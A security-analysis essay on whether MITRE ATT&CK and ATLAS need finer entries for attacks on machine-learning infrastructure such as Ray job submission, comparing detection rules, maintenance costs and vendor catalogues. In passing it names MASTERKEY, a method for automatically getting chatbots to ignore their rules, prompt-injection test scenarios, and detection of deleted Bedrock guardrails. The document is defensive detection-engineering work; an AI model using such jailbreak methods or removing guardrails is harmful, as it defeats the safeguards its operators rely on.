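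Cisco's taxonomy is quite detailed, with 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, but at its first release the company only said that it intended to publish best practices, signs of specific attacks and mitigations. Cisco also chose not to catalogue procedures, because there are so many and they change so fast.

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) looked for threats missing from ATLAS. They collected 93 threats: 26 from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from a public database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. They used a language model to extract details from more than 300 papers. They reported several attacks that ATLAS did not include, such as the theft of models through commercial APIs.

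ATLAS already has a general technique for that kind of theft, Extract AI Model. Another of their examples, MASTERKEY, is a specific method for automatically getting chatbots to ignore their rules, which is closer to a procedure than to a technique. Whether something is missing from a catalogue depends on how specific one thinks its entries should be. The weaknesses that Foundjem and colleagues found most often in machine-learning software were also ordinary ones, such as denial of service, poor input checks and memory errors. The defences they suggest include software updates and methods made for AI.

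### Rules for AI systems under general labels

Vendors have also written specific detection rules without specific ATT&CK techniques. Splunk has a rule that detects when somebody deletes a guardrail in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. A guardrail filters what a model may receive or produce. The rule looks for a single event in Amazon's logs, DeleteGuardrail, so it identifies the action about as precisely as a rule can.

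Splunk lists this guardrail-deletion rule under ATT&CK sub-technique T1685.002, which it also uses for a rule about deleting a group of logs. The label doesn't mention AI, but this doesn't make the rule less effective. The general category is even helpful, since an attacker might delete the guardrail and the logs for the same reason.

Another Splunk rule fits its ATT&CK technique less well. It detects computers contacting addresses associated with software for running language models locally, apparently to find unapproved use. Splunk lists it under T1590, the technique for gathering information about a victim's network before an attack. An analyst who relied on that label would look for an outsider mapping the company's network, although an employee trying out a model is the more likely explanation.

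Splunk was able to write the rule despite the poor label, but the label could mislead whoever receives the alert. Similarly, a bank could write a good rule to detect unfamiliar jobs submitted to Ray but tag it T1190, and an analyst might then spend an hour looking for a bug in a web server.

### Does a name prompt people to act?

Supporters of finer entries can accept all of this and still reply that naming a behaviour prompts defenders to work on it. Once job submission has an entry, somebody has to decide whether it applies to the bank. That person may discover that Ray's job history is lost at shutdown, arrange to keep it, write a detection rule and ask a tester to check the rule. Supporters can argue that nobody would take those steps for a behaviour that was only an unmentioned case within T1190.

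Commercial incentives make it plausible that more specific entries would improve detection. In a 2020 survey cited by Virkud and colleagues, 57 per cent of security professionals said they used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked. Virkud and colleagues also found 19 vendors using it in advertisements. A new technique creates a gap in each vendor's ATT&CK coverage, which the vendor has a commercial reason to fill.

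More specific entries would matter most for teams that can't write their own detection rules. Conifers found that other security tools, such as those for cloud systems and email, generate most of the alerts that analysts see. Customers can't change these tools' built-in detection logic, so they can only suppress or tolerate a noisy detection. A small company that relies on such tools depends on its vendor to consider attacks on Ray, and an ATT&CK entry might prompt the vendor to do so.

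However, the same incentive rewards a weak detection rule almost as much as a good one, because either one marks the technique as covered on a coverage chart. A vendor could tag its existing alert for cryptocurrency miners with the new technique and advertise full coverage.

In one example, named entries led to tests. The Center's project on ATLAS produced guidance for imitating attacks on AI systems, and its first scenarios used prompt injection against a company's chatbot. The project plans to connect these scenarios to Caldera, MITRE's tool for automating such tests. But the people who helped write the ATLAS entries also sponsored the scenarios, so the example shows what a well-funded project can do with a catalogue, not how outsiders respond to one.

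The container techniques that MITRE added in 2021 would be a better test, because they resemble the proposed entry and enough time has passed for vendors to respond. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) counts the rules for each technique in four public collections, including Sigma's, Elastic's and Splunk's. Its counts are only from January 2024, so they can't show how many rules existed before MITRE added the techniques.

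A proper comparison would count the detection rules for commands run in containers before and after April 2021, and check whether the later ones were better. But container use was growing quickly, so vendors might have written the rules anyway. To control for that growth, the comparison could include a similar behaviour on another fast-growing platform that had no ATT&CK entry at the time.

Red Canary's experience supports that doubt. When an unexpected technique enters its list of the most common ones, it is almost always because the company has started paying attention to a new kind of technology. For instance, it saw more abuse of cloud and identity systems after it invested in protecting them. That attention led to more detections, but it came from a business decision, and the techniques already had names.

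According to Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, 36 per cent of ATT&CK's techniques did not appear in any of 22 major industry sources. Some of these techniques may be rare, and others may be hard to see. Job submission has an advantage over most techniques because defenders can already test their rules against ShadowRay, a well-documented campaign.

A new entry's detection strategy would probably matter more than its name. If MITRE told defenders to keep the scheduler's records, list the usual submitters and compare each job with both, a vendor could build a product around that advice and a bank could check whether the product followed it. If the entry only warned of unusual jobs, vendors would have much the same excuse for not writing a rule as they had with the nine vague techniques in 2022.

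## What does it cost to maintain finer entries, and where else can the detail go?

If MITRE added a detection strategy for job submission, its staff would have to keep it up to date, and every organisation that used it would have to check its own rules and charts whenever the strategy changed. MITRE alone decides what goes into ATT&CK. It set up an advisory council in February with members from companies such as Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike, but the council has no authority over the catalogue (MITRE, 2026).

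### How fast ATT&CK has grown

MITRE normally releases a new version of ATT&CK every April and October. Version 17 listed 679 techniques and sub-techniques for company networks and cloud systems, and version 20 lists 706.

| Version | Released | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Detection strategies | Analytics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | April 2025 | 211 | 468 | Not yet introduced | Not yet introduced |
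| 18 | October 2025 | 216 | 475 | 691 | 1,739 |
| 19 | April 2026 | 222 | 475 | 697 | 1,758 |
| 20 | October 2026 | 227 | 479 | 703 | 1,770 |

ATT&CK grew by 27 entries, or 4 per cent, in a year and a half. Versions 18 and 19 each had exactly as many detection strategies as entries. Version 20 has three fewer strategies than entries, so at least three entries have no strategy.

These totals understate the work because they don't show which entries MITRE replaced. MITRE counted 475 sub-techniques in both version 18 and version 19, even though it had given several of them new parents and numbers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques*, a list of changes between the two versions, includes disabling Windows event logs as an addition, but ATT&CK had already covered that behaviour as T1562.002.

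### Three changes that users had to absorb

By 2019, ATT&CK had 244 techniques at very different levels of detail. The security company Tripwire pointed out that Masquerading, which covers many ways to disguise a malicious file, was a single entry. Spearphishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to a chosen target, had three entries, for attachments, links and messages sent through other services. PowerShell, a scripting language, had its own entry alongside a general one for scripting. Tripwire's writer thought MITRE could either admit less content or organise it better, and preferred the second.

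MITRE introduced sub-techniques in July 2020. According to Tripwire's *MITRE ATT&CK July 2020 Update* (2020), 266 techniques became 156 techniques and 272 sub-techniques, an increase of 61 per cent in the number of entries. Users had to find out whether each old technique had stayed the same, become a sub-technique, merged with something else or been removed. Tripwire expected the change to be "a bit painful" at first but thought an easier-to-use catalogue would be worth the effort. That seems to have been right, since MITRE still uses this structure.

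A better structure didn't make every division useful. Hijack Execution Flow, a technique formed in 2020, had two sub-techniques about DLLs, the files of shared code that Windows programs load when needed. In one, the attacker exploited the order in which Windows searches for a DLL. In the other, called side-loading, the attacker placed a malicious DLL beside a legitimate program and then started the program. MITRE merged the two in version 17 because their scopes overlapped and people often confused them.

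Analysts could confuse an entry for job submission with Container Administration Command in the same way, and every rule and report that used the wrong label would need correcting.

The third change came in April 2026, when MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion in two. Stealth covers attackers who avoid notice, for example by disguising a program, and Defense Impairment covers attackers who disable or damage security tools. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), a post from a security software company, gives a practical reason for the split. An analyst who suspects stealth has to investigate whether the activity is malicious, whereas one who sees signs of a damaged security tool should contain the problem immediately.

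MITRE gave Stealth the old identifier for Defense Evasion, TA0005, and gave Defense Impairment a new one, TA0112. A saved search for TA0005 still works, but it may miss new alerts about attackers disabling security tools. MITRE also merged Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, T1685, and renumbered the other sub-techniques. Splunk's rule for deleted AI guardrails uses one of the new numbers, T1685.002.

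Organisations that write their own rules must do much of the resulting work. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that the company updates the rules it supplies, but customers must remap any they wrote themselves. Each alert keeps the labels its rule had when the alert was generated, so a search for TA0005 can return old alerts about disabled tools alongside new ones about stealth. A custom rule that is still mapped to an entry MITRE has deprecated doesn't appear on Elastic's coverage chart, even if the rule works.

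The bank would be in this position with Ray, since it would have to write its own rule for malicious jobs. The work is modest for one organisation. If the bank had 40 custom rules to change and an analyst spent 15 minutes on each, the changes would take ten hours. D3 Security expects well-organised teams to finish within a sprint, a planning period that usually lasts a couple of weeks. But many organisations have to do this work, and D3 Security acknowledges that new labels alone don't make any of them safer.

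Adding an entry makes much less work for users than splitting or merging existing ones. Elastic's customers didn't have to remap anything for the completely new techniques in version 19. A new Execution technique for job submission would also leave existing mappings unchanged. But if ATT&CK added a sub-technique to Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), analysts would have to move records such as ShadowRay.

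Some tools reduce the work of an update. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes a free editor for organisations that map their security controls to ATT&CK. The editor flags every mapping whose ATT&CK entry has changed in number, name, description or mitigations, but a person still has to decide whether the mapping is right. Software that uses ATT&CK also needs updating. MITRE's *ATT&CK Versioning* lists the ATT&CK releases that each version of its programming library officially supports, and support in version 4 of the library ends at ATT&CK version 18.

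### How ATLAS has changed

ATLAS has grown much faster than ATT&CK. MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies, and took most of its tactics from ATT&CK. By September 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, gives 84 techniques for November 2025, and the May data file from MITRE (2026) has 101. The number of ATLAS techniques rose by about half in the eight months from September to May, while the number in ATT&CK rose by 8 per cent in eighteen months.

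*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has also moved to monthly releases and made it easier for outsiders to propose entries. Much of the new material concerns AI agents, which can act with little human oversight. It would be hard to keep a catalogue current on agents if it changed only twice a year.

The drawback is that users have more changes to follow. In September 2025, for example, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. The data format has changed too. The older format, used in the *mitre-atlas/atlas-data* project indexed by Ecosyste.ms, was a single file with a list of matrices. In format 6.0.0, MITRE stores each tactic and technique under its own identifier, and it now numbers releases by year and month. Programs written for the old format must be changed to read the new files.

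### An estimate for machine-learning entries

The six factors favour a new entry only for job submission, but suppose MITRE also gave model tampering and checkpoint copying an entry each, with all three worded to cover any product. Version 20 has 703 strategies for 706 entries, about one each, and 1,770 analytics, about 2.52 per strategy. At those rates, the three new entries would need about three strategies and eight analytics.

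If MITRE instead wrote a separate entry for each of the three behaviours in each of 12 products, such as Ray, MLflow and Triton, it would have 36 entries. At the same ratios, these would need about 36 strategies and 91 analytics. They would enlarge ATT&CK by 5.1 per cent, more than its entire growth from version 17 to version 20, while the three general entries would enlarge it by 0.4 per cent. Reviewing each entry before every release would take 72 reviews a year instead of six.

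The calculation assumes that:

- every behaviour applies to every product
- new entries need as many analytics as existing ones
- no analytic works for two products, except in the general entries

The first two assumptions probably make 91 too high. vLLM serves models and doesn't schedule training jobs, so it wouldn't need an entry for job submission. Ray usually runs on Linux, so a Ray entry might need only one or two analytics.

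But eight may be too low for the general entries. Ray's job history looks nothing like the Kubernetes audit log, so a rule written for one won't work on the other. If each of the 12 products needed its own analytic for each behaviour, the three general entries would have 36 analytics between them. They would still save 33 definitions, 33 sets of mitigations and 33 identifiers for users to map, but somebody would have to write the product-specific detection advice either way.

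The estimate counts entries and analytics, not hours of work. Writing a strategy for job submission would take longer than writing a second one that changed only the product name.

### Places to put the detail

That product-specific advice doesn't have to go into new ATT&CK techniques. Other options include ATT&CK Workbench, a program for keeping a private copy of ATT&CK, and catalogues that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) have built for their own technologies.

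| Place | Who maintains it | How quickly it changes | Do tools read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure examples in ATT&CK | MITRE, from incident reports | Usually every six months | Yes, but the detail is ordinary text |
| New analytics under existing techniques | MITRE | Usually every six months | Yes, if they support the format introduced in version 18 |
| A machine-learning platform tag | MITRE | Rarely | Yes, as a filter |
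| New sub-techniques | MITRE | Usually every six months | Yes |
| ATLAS entries linked to ATT&CK | MITRE's ATLAS team, with outside contributors | Monthly | Some do |
| Private entries in Workbench | The organisation that writes them | As fast as the organisation likes | Only tools that accept custom entries |
| Microsoft's Kubernetes matrix | Microsoft | Three versions between 2020 and 2022 | It is mainly a website for people to read |
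| AWS's technique catalogue | AWS's incident response team | Several times a year | It is mainly a website, but lists exact names of log events |

### Adding detail within ATT&CK

Adding the detail to a procedure example takes the least work. MITRE could add a sentence or two to the ShadowRay example under T1190 to explain that the attackers submitted jobs and that no patch was available. But the example couldn't have its own detection strategy or mitigations. It also has to describe something that happened, so it couldn't cover the use of a stolen Ray token until somebody reports a case.

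New analytics would add more detail. T1190 already has seven, and MITRE could add a list of approved submitters to its Linux and container analytics without giving anything a new number, but it doesn't seem to make such changes often. Between versions 18 and 20, MITRE added a net 12 detection strategies and 31 analytics, or about 2.6 analytics per strategy. That is close to the usual ratio, so most of the new analytics probably came with new entries. However, MITRE may have removed some analytics and added others, which net totals wouldn't show.

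With a platform tag, defenders could see which entries apply to machine-learning systems. MITRE would also have a natural place for product-independent advice. T1190 could have an eighth analytic, for machine-learning platforms, as it already has one for ESXi.

The precedents for such a tag are mixed. In version 16, released in October 2024, MITRE replaced the platforms Azure AD, Office 365 and Google Workspace, all named after products, with general categories. Six months later, in version 17, it added ESXi, which is also a product. MITRE would therefore probably prefer a general machine-learning platform to one for Ray, but it hasn't ruled out product names.

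Someone would have to decide which of the 706 entries should get the machine-learning tag, which would take about 59 hours at five minutes each. Most Linux techniques would also work on a Ray cluster, so the tag might end up on hundreds of entries and not narrow the list much. It would be more useful if MITRE applied it only where the advice for machine-learning systems was different.

New sub-techniques are the most visible option and the hardest to undo, as the DLL merger showed. They suit behaviour that is always a form of the parent technique. For example, downloading a model from a registry could go under Data from Information Repositories. AWS has divided T1190 by product in its catalogue, which is a trial of the idea most relevant to Ray.

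### Using ATLAS for the detail

An entry on job submission would appear sooner in ATLAS. It would fit ATLAS's Execution tactic, and because ATLAS has monthly releases, it could be published within weeks of approval. A reference field could point to the closest ATT&CK technique.

Those references need maintenance too. In ATLAS's 2026.07 release, the Defense Evasion tactic still refers to TA0005, which is now the ID for Stealth, a narrower tactic. The mismatch is small because ATLAS's tactic is mostly about avoiding detection. But no ATLAS tactic refers to Defense Impairment, so a defender who started from ATLAS would have no direct route to ATT&CK's techniques for disabling security tools.

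Some security tools can read ATLAS. According to Vectra AI, MITRE offers the data in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency team, publishes *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern*, a copy for the widely used threat-sharing program MISP. Somebody has to update this copy after each monthly ATLAS release. An organisation whose tools display only ATT&CK would have to keep the ATLAS labels somewhere else.

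### Private entries in Workbench

The bank can add its own entries without waiting for either catalogue. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's free program, *ATT&CK Workbench*, lets a team annotate ATT&CK, add techniques and mitigations, and keep the result up to date with MITRE's releases. *Building custom ATT&CK content with Workbench*, a guide by the security firm dogesec, explains that Workbench starts out empty and that most users begin by importing MITRE's official collections.

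Richard Struse, who led the Center at the time, told SC Media that organisations had been forced to keep ATT&CK and their local knowledge in separate places. Workbench puts them together. If the bank added an entry for job submission, it could list its cluster's usual submitters there and update the entry the day a new team started using Ray.

The bank would also have to do all the maintenance. When MITRE renumbered T1562, anyone with private notes about it had to decide where those notes belonged. Other tools may not accept the private entry, either. Elastic's menu for labelling a custom rule lists only ATT&CK version 19 techniques, so the bank couldn't choose its own entry.

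A private entry is of little use to other organisations. If 50 banks each wrote one for job submission, they would probably define it in 50 different ways, and their incidents would be hard to compare. But Workbench lets teams share their extensions, so a group of banks could agree on one entry, and MITRE could later use it as a draft.

### Microsoft's Kubernetes matrix

In April 2020, Microsoft published a matrix of attacks on Kubernetes in the same format as ATT&CK, and within a year it had withdrawn several entries. Microsoft's *Secure containerized environments with updated threat matrix for Kubernetes* (2021) explains that the entry for exposed Kubernetes dashboards had become less relevant because cloud providers were dropping the dashboard and newer versions required a login. Another entry concerned Tiller, a component that the installation tool Helm had stopped using.

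Microsoft replaced the dashboard entry with a more general one, Exposed sensitive interfaces, which has lasted much better. The third version of the matrix, described in Microsoft's *Mitigate threats with the new threat matrix for Kubernetes* (2022), extended the entry to attackers who are already inside the cluster and use such interfaces to learn about it.

An entry called "Exposed Ray dashboard" could become outdated just as quickly, since Ray's developers are making Ray require a token by default. Older clusters would remain vulnerable, as older Kubernetes dashboards did, so MITRE or Microsoft would still have to cover them. A general entry for schedulers that accept jobs without authentication would include those clusters and still be useful after Ray had changed.

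The third version also linked Microsoft's entries to ATT&CK. When ATT&CK had no matching container technique, Microsoft looked for another technique based on the same idea. It linked Backdoor Container, for example, to Create or Modify System Process, because in both cases the attacker uses a service that restarts malicious code automatically. Some of Microsoft's entries had no match. A detailed catalogue can therefore be linked to a general one even if some entries have no counterpart.

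Microsoft's matrix had its greatest influence through ATT&CK, whose container techniques it inspired. The matrix itself had gone more than two years without an update when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, checked it in May 2025. The index's entry, *Threat Matrix for Kubernetes*, dates the last change to the website's files to February 2023. A vendor can produce a detailed catalogue quickly, but it can also stop maintaining it when its priorities change.

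### The AWS technique catalogue

The Threat Technique Catalog for AWS is more active. It includes only methods that AWS's incident response team has seen used against customers, not those known only from research. The team tries not to create a new technique when one of MITRE's will do. Instead, it keeps MITRE's entry and adds the names of the events that appear in CloudTrail, AWS's log of activity in a customer's account.

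This kind of detail would help the bank with checkpoint theft. A defender who read only ATT&CK's Data from Cloud Storage entry might know to look for unusual reads, but not that CloudTrail records them as GetObject events, or that it does so only if the customer has turned on that type of logging.

AWS also has its own sub-techniques. Under T1190, it has separate entries for applications on EC2, its rented virtual machines, and on EKS, its Kubernetes service. It divides Compute Hijacking, the use of a victim's machines for purposes such as mining, among four services.

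In its EKS entry under T1190, AWS treats exploiting the application as a prerequisite and describes what an attacker then does inside the container, such as collecting credentials and moving through the cluster. This is useful, but most of it goes beyond initial access. Another T1190 entry covers firewall rules that let in too much traffic. AWS acknowledges that such entries aren't strictly techniques, and includes them to count how often attackers benefit from these mistakes. A Ray sub-technique of T1190 could easily drift as the EKS entry does, from how an attacker reaches the cluster to everything a job can do there.

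AWS updates the catalogue often. It announced three new entries in March 2026, then added five more and revised three in June. Because the catalogue follows ATT&CK's structure, AWS also has to keep up with MITRE's changes. For example, the AWS matrix has included a Defense Evasion column, which no longer matches ATT&CK.

The catalogue seems to have been worth the effort for AWS. According to the programme for fwd:cloudsec (2026), a cloud security conference, the catalogue let the team track types of incident systematically for the first time. The team then wrote response plans for the most common ones, and its figures helped make the case for requiring multi-factor authentication on customers' most powerful accounts. This is the team's own assessment, but it describes specific decisions that depended on detailed categories.

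AWS's catalogue would be hard to copy for Ray. AWS runs the platform and investigates incidents for many customers, so one team sees enough cases to count them. Most Ray users run their own clusters, and Anyscale and the open-source project may not hear about an attack. A cloud provider or security company with many Ray customers would be better placed to keep such a catalogue. AWS said when it launched its catalogue that it has also contributed to ATT&CK, so detail from a vendor's catalogue can still reach everyone else.

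### One malicious job, recorded in three layers

An organisation can combine several of these options. Suppose the attacker who stole the contractor's token submits a job to the bank's private Ray cluster. The gateway in front of the cluster logs an address that has never submitted a job before. Ray's job history, which the bank copies to separate storage, contains a command that nobody has used in the past 30 days. The bank could record the event like this:

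| Layer | What the bank records | Who keeps it up to date | What would make it change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic technique | Valid Accounts (T1078): the attacker used a stolen token | MITRE | A new version of ATT&CK |
| Workflow behaviour | Job submission: the attacker asked a cluster scheduler to run code | The bank, in Workbench, unless MITRE adds an entry | A change in how attackers use schedulers |
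| Product-specific analytic | A new address in the gateway's log, followed within a minute by an unfamiliar command in Ray's job history | The bank's own analysts | A Ray upgrade, or a new team using the cluster |

The bank's analysts can see from the generic technique that they need to replace the token and look for other places where the attacker used it. It is also the part that other organisations will recognise in a shared report. The analysts can see from the workflow behaviour that they should check the scheduler's records and consider controls such as checking jobs before they start. The analytic detects the next job of the same kind.

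Most changes would affect only one layer. If the cluster had been open to the internet and the attacker hadn't needed a token, the bank would replace Valid Accounts with Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) or External Remote Services. If the bank moved its training from Ray to Kubeflow, it would need a new analytic, but the attacker's behaviour would still be job submission. If MITRE renumbered Valid Accounts, the bank would change one label. A single entry for "malicious Ray job with a stolen token" would need rewriting in all three cases.

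The bank has to keep the layers connected, or an analyst who receives the alert won't see the advice in the other two. A small team may not have time to run Workbench. It could get most of the benefit by tagging its rule with the ATT&CK technique, writing "job submission to a compute cluster" in the rule's description, and noting there which logs to check first.
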